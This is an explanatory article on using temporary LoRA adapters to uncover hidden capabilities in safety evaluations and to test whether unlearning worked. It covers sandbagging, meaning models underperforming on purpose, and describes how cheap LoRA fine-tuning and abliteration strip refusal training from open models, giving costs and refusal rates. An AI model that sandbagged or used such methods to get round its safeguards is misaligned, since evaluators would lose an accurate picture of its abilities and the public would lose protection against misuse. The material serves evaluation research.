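# LoRA adapters as a temporary probe for hidden capabilities in safety evaluation and unlearning

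## How LoRA works, and what hidden capabilities and unlearning are

Before a large language model is released, developers and government institutes test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. They give the model questions or tasks and count its successes. The score measures only how the model did on those prompts, and the model may be capable of more. The prompts may have been poorly written. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, which can hide an ability that a determined user could bring back. The model may also be doing badly on purpose.

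A hidden capability is something a model can do that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to show the most it can do, whether by prompting, further training or other means. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Evaluators can't tell from scores alone whether a model is sandbagging or lacks the skill, so they want tools that go beyond prompting.

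Further training is one such tool, and it can change a score substantially. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six worked examples in the prompt and 89.5% after fine-tuning. Some of that 49-point gain may reflect a skill the model already had, and some may have come from the training data, but the two scores don't show how much came from each.

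A language model runs as a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its weights, and full fine-tuning is further training that can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, alongside them. Here, "base model" means the model before an adapter is attached, though elsewhere it often means a model that has had no instruction training. A temporary adapter is one that researchers train only to reveal or reactivate a capability and then discard.

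### The adapter and its arithmetic

Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x into the output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds two thin matrices: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together, and the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The effective weight is therefore W + (α/r)BA. A and B together are the LoRA adapter, r is its rank, and α is a constant that scales its contribution. In practice, many of a model's matrices each get their own pair, and people also call the whole collection an adapter. A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those numbers back to full width, so the rank limits how varied the adapter's change can be. At rank 1, the adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output.

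A rank-r adapter on a d by k matrix has r(d + k) trainable numbers. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about seven billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter on it has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.39% as many.

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of a 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
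| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |

LoRA was originally meant to save storage and memory. Hu and colleagues put rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. QLoRA, a later variant, saves more memory by compressing the frozen weights to four bits each before training the adapter on top, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

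A case in two dimensions shows what attaching and detaching mean. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, let B be the column (0, 1), let A be the row (1, 0), and set α/r to 1. Then BA is a two-by-two matrix with a single 1, in the lower left corner. For the input x = (1, 0):

- before attaching, the output is Wx = (1, 0);
- with the adapter attached, Ax = 1 and BAx = (0, 1), so the output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1);
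- after detaching, the output is Wx = (1, 0) again.

W never changed, and the adapter had no effect on inputs that A maps to zero. For x = (0, 1), Ax is zero, so the output is (0, 1) with or without the adapter. Engineers can keep BA separate and stop adding it, or merge it into W for speed and subtract it later. Hu and colleagues proposed the subtraction as a quick way to switch a deployed model from one task to another.

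Training has to find A and B. LoRA fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at the start and training begins from exactly the unchanged model. Now write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the effective weight, that is, a matrix recording how fast the loss would rise with each entry, and write s for α/r. Full fine-tuning would subtract a small multiple of G from W. In LoRA the same G passes through the chain rule to the two thin matrices, as Oh, Baik and Lee (2026), in *SDS-LoRA*, set out:

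gradient of A = s BᵀG

gradient of B = s GAᵀ

(The raised T means the matrix is transposed, so its rows and columns are swapped.) B starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero too, so the first step changes only B. A begins to change once B is nonzero.

One training step can produce the adapter in the two-dimensional example above. Suppose A starts at (1, 0), B starts at (0, 0), and the wanted output for x = (1, 0) is (1, 1). The actual output is (1, 0), so the error is (0, −1). With half the squared error as the loss, G is the error times the input, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is −1 in the lower left corner. The gradient of B is then GAᵀ = (0, −1). A step with learning rate 1 changes B to (0, 1), its value in the example. One step of full fine-tuning would have reached the same effective weight.

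If A instead starts at (0, 1), GAᵀ is zero. Both gradients are then zero and the adapter learns nothing, although the loss is no lower than before and full fine-tuning would reduce it immediately. Random starting values make a complete mismatch practically impossible in a real model, but partial mismatches are normal. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a LoRA step changes the effective weight by roughly −ηs²(BBᵀG + GAᵀA), which is a filtered version of G. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact part of the gradient that this filter blocks. It is (I − UUᵀ)G(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of B and the rows of A, respectively. This restriction applies to one step at a time, because A and B change during training and the blocked directions change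 with them.

Oh and colleagues found that the entries of trained A and B matrices concentrate on a few strong directions, which then receive most of the next gradient. An adapter of rank 64 may therefore effectively use far fewer than 64 dimensions, so the rank a paper reports is best treated as an upper limit on the dimensions used.

### Why so small a change can alter behaviour

It is odd, on the face of it, that adjusting well under 1% as many numbers as a model has should turn it into a different performer. A large part of the explanation comes from work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training can still solve a task reasonably well. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it as follows. They froze all D weights of a trained model at their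 values θ₀ and set

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where z is a list of d trainable numbers, starting at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those d numbers over all D weights. Then they trained z alone, for many values of d, and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning got 85%, the bar stood at 76.5%.

This method differs from LoRA because its random projection ignores the matrix structure of the model, but the result shaped LoRA. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach the threshold on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on a larger data set of paired questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks. The threshold is lenient, since guessing on a yes-or-no task already earns a good part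 of the score, but a few hundred numbers is still very few for a model the size of RoBERTa-Large.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of the test tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although the model was only being trained to fill in missing words and had never been trained on those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted this as compression, meaning that the more a model has learned in pre-training, the less has to be added to specify a particular task. This is encouraging for elicitation because it suggests that brief fine-tuning often works by selecting among things the model has already learned.

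Hu and colleagues applied the idea to individual weight matrices and guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each one has a low rank. Their tests on GPT-3 supported this for the tasks they chose. Adapters on two attention matrices per layer scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64 on turning questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, and results varied by about half a point between runs.

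Hu and colleagues also compared the trained adapter with the matrix it modified. In one attention matrix halfway up GPT-3, the rank-4 change had a size of 6.91 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), against 61.95 for the original matrix. The part of the original matrix lying along the adapter's directions had a size of only 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions. The adapter was therefore amplifying something faint but already present in the weights, by a factor of about 21.5. They concluded that adapters may strengthen features "learned but not emphasized in the general pre-training model", which is close to a description of a hidden capability in terms of weights. This evidence comes from a detailed look at a single matrix and a task that nobody had tried to hide, so it makes the mechanism plausible for elicitation but doesn't demonstrate it there.

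A low-rank adapter can lack the capacity for a task that requires a model to learn much that is new. Hu and colleagues, who invented LoRA, noted that if the new task were in a different language from the pre-training text, retraining the whole model could certainly outperform a small adapter.

### Where LoRA matches full fine-tuning and where it trails

One possible reason for a failed adapter probe is that LoRA is a weaker way of training than full fine-tuning. How much weaker it is has been disputed since the beginning. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. On the eight language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, their rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-Base averaged 87.2 against 86.4 for full fine-tuning, though they took the full fine-tuning figures from earlier publications. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the same rank on six of the eight tasks, and LoRA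 scored 83.4 against 85.2 for full fine-tuning. On the larger RoBERTa, LoRA was 2.0 points behind. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), in its review of earlier work, traces some inflated claims to early comparisons that used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score. A 2022 re-test used separate data for these two steps and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. LoRA came out 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

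The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was wider on harder material. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on code and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the main matrices. After training on about 73 million tokens (word fragments) of programming questions and answers, the model solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%, so a high enough rank closed the gap. With up to 20 billion tokens of raw code, a gap remained even at rank 256, which reached 22.4% against 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, although the 2021 guess that such changes are low-rank had held on easier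 tasks.

The most careful defence of LoRA since then is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, as if they had run out of capacity. The results may disagree with those of Biderman and colleagues partly because Thinking Machines measured loss on text in these experiments, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems.

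In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training rewards the right ones, even a rank-1 adapter performed as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the training provides. A right-or-wrong reward carries about one bit per attempt, so their run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

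They found that, whatever its rank, LoRA performed worse in some settings with large batches, meaning many examples per training step, and when the adapters were only on the attention matrices. Hu and colleagues had used that placement, and many later papers copied it.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on held-out text in all 72 matched pairs of runs, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The adapters had 3.1 to 12.6% as many parameters as the model, which would correspond to ranks of about 64 to 256 on a 4096-wide matrix, so the 98% figure may not apply to a rank-8 adapter.

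These results are mostly encouraging for elicitation, because a probe usually involves a small data set and a short run, and LoRA does nearly as well as full fine-tuning under those conditions. But LoRA needs a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs, while *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a typical ratio of about 33. An evaluator who reused the full fine-tuning rate would undertrain the adapter and might mistake the poor result for a missing capability. All of these comparisons used ordinary models, not ones that developers have hardened against fine-tuning.

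LoRA also usually does less damage to a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does. In the programming experiment, Biderman and colleagues also tested the models on three general benchmarks of common sense and science. Llama-2-7B scored 0.414 after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods learn the new task equally well, but found that a different choice of α and learning rate could make it forget more. The paper traced the forgetting to what it calls intruder dimensions. Every matrix has principal directions, ranked by how strongly it stretches an input along them. Full fine-tuning slightly changed the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, the intruders, almost at right angles to all the old ones. Shrinking the intruders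 after training restored much of the lost general ability with little loss on the new task. An adapter can therefore change a model's other abilities as well as adding the trained skill.

### Unlearning, and the tests that go with it

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. For example, a developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of how to culture a pathogen but keep its ability to teach biology. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would be the cleanest method, but it costs as much as building the original model, so unlearning methods adjust the finished weights instead. They generally use a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds material on which its performance should not change. A simple method raises the model's loss on the forget set while keeping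 it low on the retain set. This is difficult because dangerous and harmless biology rely on much of the same knowledge.

Two tests recur in this work. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the questions cover neighbouring and preparatory facts, so researchers can publish them without publishing instructions. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, covers general knowledge in 57 subjects from law to physics. Both tests offer four answers per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Researchers hope unlearning will lower the WMDP score towards 25% while barely changing the MMLU score.

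Like any low score on a safety test, a WMDP score of 25% after unlearning may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has only stopped giving the right answers. To find out which, researchers use a relearning attack, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model, with an adapter or in full, and check whether the removed content returns. If the fine-tuning data contains the answers to the test questions, a recovered score may only show that the model has learned them again. If the data doesn't contain the answers and the model still recovers them, they were probably still in the weights.

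## Why the adapter is discarded, and what its result can prove

Evaluators attach a temporary adapter to learn what capabilities the base model contains, because the developer plans to release the base weights or already has. Releasing the model with the adapter attached would mean releasing a different model, with one skill strengthened and others possibly damaged.

Removing an unmerged adapter restores the base model exactly, with one exception noted in the documentation for Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used LoRA library. Some settings also train the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, and switching the adapter off then doesn't bring back the original outputs. Merging an adapter and later subtracting it can leave a smaller discrepancy, because computers store weights to limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and subtracting 0.003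 then gives about 0.996. An evaluator who has merged an adapter does better to reload the original weights than to subtract the adapter.

Evaluators can also try many adapters on one copy of the model. The Hugging Face library can hold several in memory and apply a different one, or none, to each input in a batch. In another library, PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function temporarily switches adapters off, so one loaded model can serve as both the trained version and the untrained reference. An evaluator could train one adapter on biology and another on computer security, starting both from the same weights. With full fine-tuning, the evaluator would need a fresh copy of the model for each attempt, or the second result would partly reflect the first round of training.

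An adapter that unlocks a hazardous skill is also dangerous in itself, because it is a small file that anyone with the same base model could attach, and it may contain some of the text it was trained on. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter can hold by training adapters on sequences of random tokens, which can only be learned by memorizing them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a seven-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes. A laboratory may have good reasons to archive a hazardous adapter securely, but it shouldn't publish or deploy one.

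### Adapters that stay in the model

Some unlearning methods instead keep the adapter, because it carries the unlearning and removing it would undo the work. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) freezes the base model and trains an adapter on negative examples, which contradict a fact or replace it with a false one ("The capital of France is Lyon"). The model is then deployed with the adapter attached. Liu and colleagues see an advantage in preserving the original model "for future reuse or rollback". This is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It would be a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download, since a user who received the adapter as a separate file could leave it out.

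*MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to implant facts in two small models, then edited the adapter itself so that it would lose some facts and keep others. The base model stayed frozen throughout. On Llama 3.2-3B, the method suppressed 77.4% of the facts to be forgotten and preserved 71.6% of those to be kept. Negating the whole adapter suppressed 99.8% of the facts to be forgotten but preserved only 0.4% of those to be kept, so getting rid of the adapter was not a solution here.

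A developer can also merge the adapter into the weights before release. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, trains an adapter to raise the model's loss on hazardous text. Before the input reaches the adapter, a projection removes the main directions that related harmless questions activate, so the model handles those questions mostly as before. The released matrix is then W + (α/r)BAP, where P is the projection, leaving no separate file to detach. On the Qwen3.5-4B model, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. Ronchetti also reports that an ordinary LoRA edit lost half its effect within 30 steps of further fine-tuning, while the projected one held for all 100 steps of the test. That is a modest attack, and a longer or better-tuned one might undo more of the edit.

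An adapter's changes to a model's weights can also be used for diagnosis, without a test score. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) look for backdoors in image classifiers, meaning secret triggers that make a classifier assign any picture to a class chosen by an attacker. They train an adapter towards each class in turn, then measure the size of the weight change and how closely it aligns with the frozen matrix. They hypothesize that a model needs only a small, well-aligned change to learn something it has already absorbed. They use two versions of the probe, one on clean images and one on images generated from the model itself. The two versions picked the same class for 69.7% of 89 classifiers with backdoors, and that class was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, the combined shortlist of about two classes contained the right one only 63.0% of the time. Whether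 the size of an adapter's weight change would be as informative about a language model's hidden skills is an open question.

### From a higher score to a hidden capability

Most probes of language models do rely on the score. The argument that a capability was there all along has three premises:

1. The score rises when the evaluator trains and attaches the adapter.
2. The training data did not contain the tested content.
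3. A comparable model that lacks the capability gains much less from the same training.

If all three hold, the best explanation is that the capability was already in the weights. The same argument applies to full fine-tuning, and much of the evidence on it comes from relearning attacks in general rather than just those using LoRA.

Fine-tuning may have taught the model a capability instead of revealing one it already had. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection, describing parameter changes as "effectively producing a new model rather than probing the same post-unlearning one". Using a low-rank adapter doesn't settle the matter, because the arithmetic doesn't support the claim that such an adapter is too small to teach the model anything.

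Each of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B contains an MLP, a block of three large matrices that processes each token separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the sides of these matrices as 4,096 and 14,336. A rank-8 adapter on one matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 147,456 trainable numbers, so an adapter covering all three matrices in every layer has 14,155,776. At the 2 bits per number that Tan and colleagues measured on smaller models, this adapter could store about 28 million bits, far more than the 8,000 bits needed for the answers to 4,000 four-option questions.

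Capacity is only an upper limit, but Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* that training can use it. They collected obscure facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to give correctly under any of several prompts. They then trained rank-1 adapters, which have an eighth as many parameters as the rank-8 one, on the same three MLP matrices for ten passes over the data. The model learned all of the facts when trained on 500, and 98% when trained on 3,000. Some of those facts may already have been in the weights, since a hidden capability would also fail to appear under a few prompts, but that is unlikely to account for nearly all of the 3,000.

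An adapter can also store information without drawing on anything the base model has learned. Tan and colleagues attached rank-16 adapters to a tiny pre-trained model of 2.2 million parameters and to a copy with random weights that had never seen any text. When training could also adjust the scale of the model's outputs, the adapter on the random copy stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 on the pre-trained model. Using a small adapter therefore doesn't rule out that training taught the model the capability, so the argument that the capability was already present has to rest on the premises.

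### Testing the premises

Accuracy on the forget set can rise after fine-tuning for reasons other than recovered knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an unlearned version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, whose forget-set accuracy rose by 16.5 points after a relearning attack. Its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model and fine-tuning had partly repaired it. An evaluator who tested only the forget set would have attributed the gain to recovered hazardous knowledge.

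The type of test also limits what a higher score can prove. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning another unlearned version of the same model considerably raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the model mostly repeated a single token when it had to write out an answer. It could use the knowledge to choose between options, but that is far from being useful to someone planning an attack. A model that refuses to answer can also score well below 25% on a four-option test. If training only gets it to start guessing, its score will rise to about 25% without showing any knowledge of the subject.

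The training data should not contain the tested content, but removing duplicate questions is not enough to ensure this, because one fact may imply another and different questions may share an answer. One model that Pletenev and colleagues trained on ten new facts reliably answered 111 questions that it had never got right before. About a quarter of these shared an answer with one of the ten training questions, although at most ten of the 111 could have been training questions themselves. The original model had refused to answer roughly another fifth. With the same adapter, the model also never correctly answered 409 questions that it had always got right before.

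Evaluators can reduce this problem by training on one set of facts and testing on others that can't be guessed from them, as Deeb and Roger did in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Separating the data works less well for skills than for facts, because training a model on some sums may also make it better at others. Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on 2,000 three-digit additions, and accuracy on different additions rose from 77% to about 95%. The adapters had stored only about 193 bits specific to their training examples, a tenth of a bit per sum, so memorised answers don't explain the gain. The model may have improved at addition or only at formatting its answers, and separating the training and test data can't show which.

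A control model helps here, ideally the same model retrained from scratch without the content in question. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for unlearned image generators, which it fine-tuned for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class. With celebrity faces, every unlearned model then produced the forgotten class more often than the control did, which suggests that some of the information had survived. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced it less often than the control did. Without the control, any return of the digits might have looked like recovery, even though a model that had never seen them learned them faster.

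*UNO* didn't run the comparison on its largest dataset because retraining the generator would have taken too much compute. The same is usually true of large language models, so evaluators have to use a substitute, such as a model of similar size whose developers filtered out the relevant text. A substitute may differ from the tested model in other ways. If it learns more slowly in general, the tested model will appear to have a hidden capability even if it has none. If it lacks related knowledge as well as the tested facts, the comparison can't show whether the tested model had a hidden capability or just used that related knowledge to learn a new one faster. The two models should at least start with the same score, since, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out, gains from different starting accuracies are hard to compare.

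The speed of improvement is another clue to whether the model already had a capability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" over them. When further fine-tuning made a wrapped capability useful again, the model recovered it within a few training steps. An evaluator can therefore train separate adapters on, say, 5, 20, 100 and 500 examples and plot the scores. A jump after five examples suggests that the capability was already there, while slow improvement looks more like ordinary learning. The curve is only suggestive by itself, because models also learn some new things quickly, most commonly an answer format. Comparing it with a control model's curve makes it more informative.

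Training the adapter by reinforcement learning can also make it less likely to teach the model the capability being tested. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data of another task and trained the same rank-4 adapter in two ways. Adapters that learned from written answers stored 92% of the information in the codes. Adapters trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced the right code and so was rarely rewarded. A capability that returns under reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to have come from the training data, at least when the answers are hard to guess. On a four-option test, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so rewards could still teach the model the answers to the training questions.

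Prompting can corroborate an adapter's result. Recovering knowledge by prompting alone avoids the objection that training may have taught the model the answer, provided the prompt doesn't give it away. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses prompts that emphasise the keywords the original model relied on, and its method recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as repeated sampling of answers. But prompting can't always replace an adapter. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found cases where other recovery strategies failed and only relearning through changes to the weights brought the knowledge back.

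If an evaluator is worried that someone will download a model and fine-tune it for harm, an adapter that provides the skill after little training is bad news whether it revealed the skill or taught it. But if the evaluator is testing whether a model is sandbagging, or whether unlearning removed some knowledge, the answer depends on which of the two the adapter did.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model scores 26% on a test of 400 four-option questions about a hazardous subject. An evaluator trains an adapter on other facts from the subject, chosen so that they don't give away the tested answers, and the score rises to 60%. A control model that had never seen texts on the subject also starts at 26% and reaches 30% after the same training.

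Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

| | Score before | Score after | Estimated share known before | Estimated share known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 26% | 60% | 1% | 47% |
| Control model | 26% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The control's four-point gain could be chance, since the standard error of a difference between two scores on 400 questions is about three points. If the gain is real, the training adds about four points for a model with no background in the subject, which leaves 30 of the tested model's 34 points unexplained. After correcting for guessing, the two models differ by 40 percentage points, or about 160 questions. The most likely explanation is that the tested model already had most of that knowledge. Its 60% score would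 have been weak evidence of this if the control had risen to 55%, and would mean very little if the training data had included the tested facts.

The 47% may also be too low an estimate of what the model knows, because a different adapter might bring out more.

### When the probe finds nothing

If the tested model had stayed at 26%, it might have lacked the knowledge, or the evaluator might have trained the adapter badly. One failed adapter can't prove that the knowledge is absent, because that would require showing that no adapter could recover it, whereas proving that it is present takes only one adapter that works.

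An adapter may fail to recover a capability because it was trained on the wrong data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on text that didn't contain the forgotten facts. Data about the same people or things in a different format didn't bring the facts back, but data about other people or things in the same format did. An evaluator who had tried only the data about the same people or things might have concluded that the unlearning worked. *BLUR* (2025) found some recovery even from barely related text, and more from text close to the forgotten subject. It measured overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the improvement may reflect the original wording returning rather than the facts. Since the two papers disagree about whether topic or format matters more, an evaluator should vary both before believing a null result.

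The wrong learning rate or placement can also make a probe fail. Tan and colleagues put a rank-3 adapter on the attention matrices of a small Qwen model, and it stored 0.53 bits per trainable number at one learning rate and nothing at a rate three times higher. A rank-1 adapter of similar size on the MLP matrices stored about 2.3 bits per trainable number at both rates. A probe can also fail if it is trained for too few steps or if developers have hardened the model against fine-tuning.

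Evaluators can make a null result more informative by hiding a skill in a similar model, running the same training, and counting how often the skill comes back. They also need to account for false alarms, since training can raise the scores of honest models too, as it sometimes did in a sandbagging exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators start out thinking a model is 50% likely to have a hidden skill, and that the probe raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. If the probe finds 80% of hidden skills, a null result lowers that probability from 50% to 17%. If it finds only 30%, the probability falls to 42%. Researchers measure the detection rate on skills they hid deliberately, and a skill that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to bring out.

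## Removing refusals to see what lies behind them: Llama 2-Chat and gpt-oss

A model that refuses a request is the simplest case of a hidden capability, because the evaluator can see that it didn't attempt an answer. The evaluator still doesn't know how well it would have answered. Meta gave Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models, a lot of safety training before releasing it in 2023. Later that year, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that a LoRA adapter could undo that training cheaply.

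The researchers trained adapters on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, storing the frozen weights at eight bits to save memory. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including on generating the training examples. They kept the data, the trained weights and the exact method private, and the paper doesn't report the adapters' rank. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA can remove refusals, but not how small an adapter can be and still do so.

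The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) on RefusalBench, a test that Lermen and colleagues wrote. With the adapter attached, it refused 5 (0.6%). On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful instructions, the original models refused almost everything, while the 70B model with its adapter refused 5. Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around safety training, but the original models still refused 35 to 55% of the AdvBench instructions.

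RefusalBench also has 103 requests about copyright, a subject Lermen and colleagues left out of the training data. With these included, the overall refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright. The adapter evidently weakened refusals beyond the subjects it was trained on, although many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless.

The 70B model kept its general ability. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short text. When Lermen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mixtral, a newer open model, with its weights stored at four bits, both scores fell by about 0.7 points.

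Removing refusals has since become faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing them from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than 50 cents with QLoRA, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. Another technique, abliteration, needs no fine-tuning. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing and removes it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models from four open families with their predecessors and finds that abliteration has not become uniformly harder. Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

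### Answering is not the same as knowing

Lermen and colleagues trained on harmful requests together with answers, so the adapter could have taught the model some of what it later wrote. That is unlikely to explain much, given how little training they did and how varied the test requests were. Abliteration provides better evidence. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), for example, estimates the refusal direction from AdvBench prompts, which gives the model no answers to learn from, so any knowledge in its later answers must already have been in the weights. Refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers, and an adapter can reverse that change.

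A low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate, or useful to an attacker. Lermen and colleagues detected most refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", so a wrong or meaningless answer counted as compliance. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* points out that a check for fixed opening phrases can also miss refusals that begin with sympathy, and uses another language model as the judge instead. For the 70B model on RefusalBench, Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers for missed refusals, but not for factual errors. Their paper includes a sample answer that a refusal test would count as compliance, a plan for an AI to kill everyone. The plan's first step is "Gain control of the internet", and its only guidance on how to do that is to hack large internet providers or exploit unspecified weaknesses in the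 network.

MMLU measures general knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether a model without refusals is dangerous. To learn that, someone has to test the model on hazardous tasks and compare its performance with that of experts or models that are already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They took that role themselves by training a near-final version of the model further with reinforcement learning. They mention no adapter and give no rank, so their results are evidence about further training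 in general and not about LoRA. Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, which suggests that an adapter might have done as well, but Wallace and colleagues didn't test that.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed about the same. They also trained for capability in biology and computer security. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and a mixture of problems that included the WMDP questions, so they couldn't have used those questions as a test afterwards. For computer security, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

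The effect of refusals was clearest on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. The model was also trained on biology, so not all of the gain came from knowledge that refusals had hidden, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

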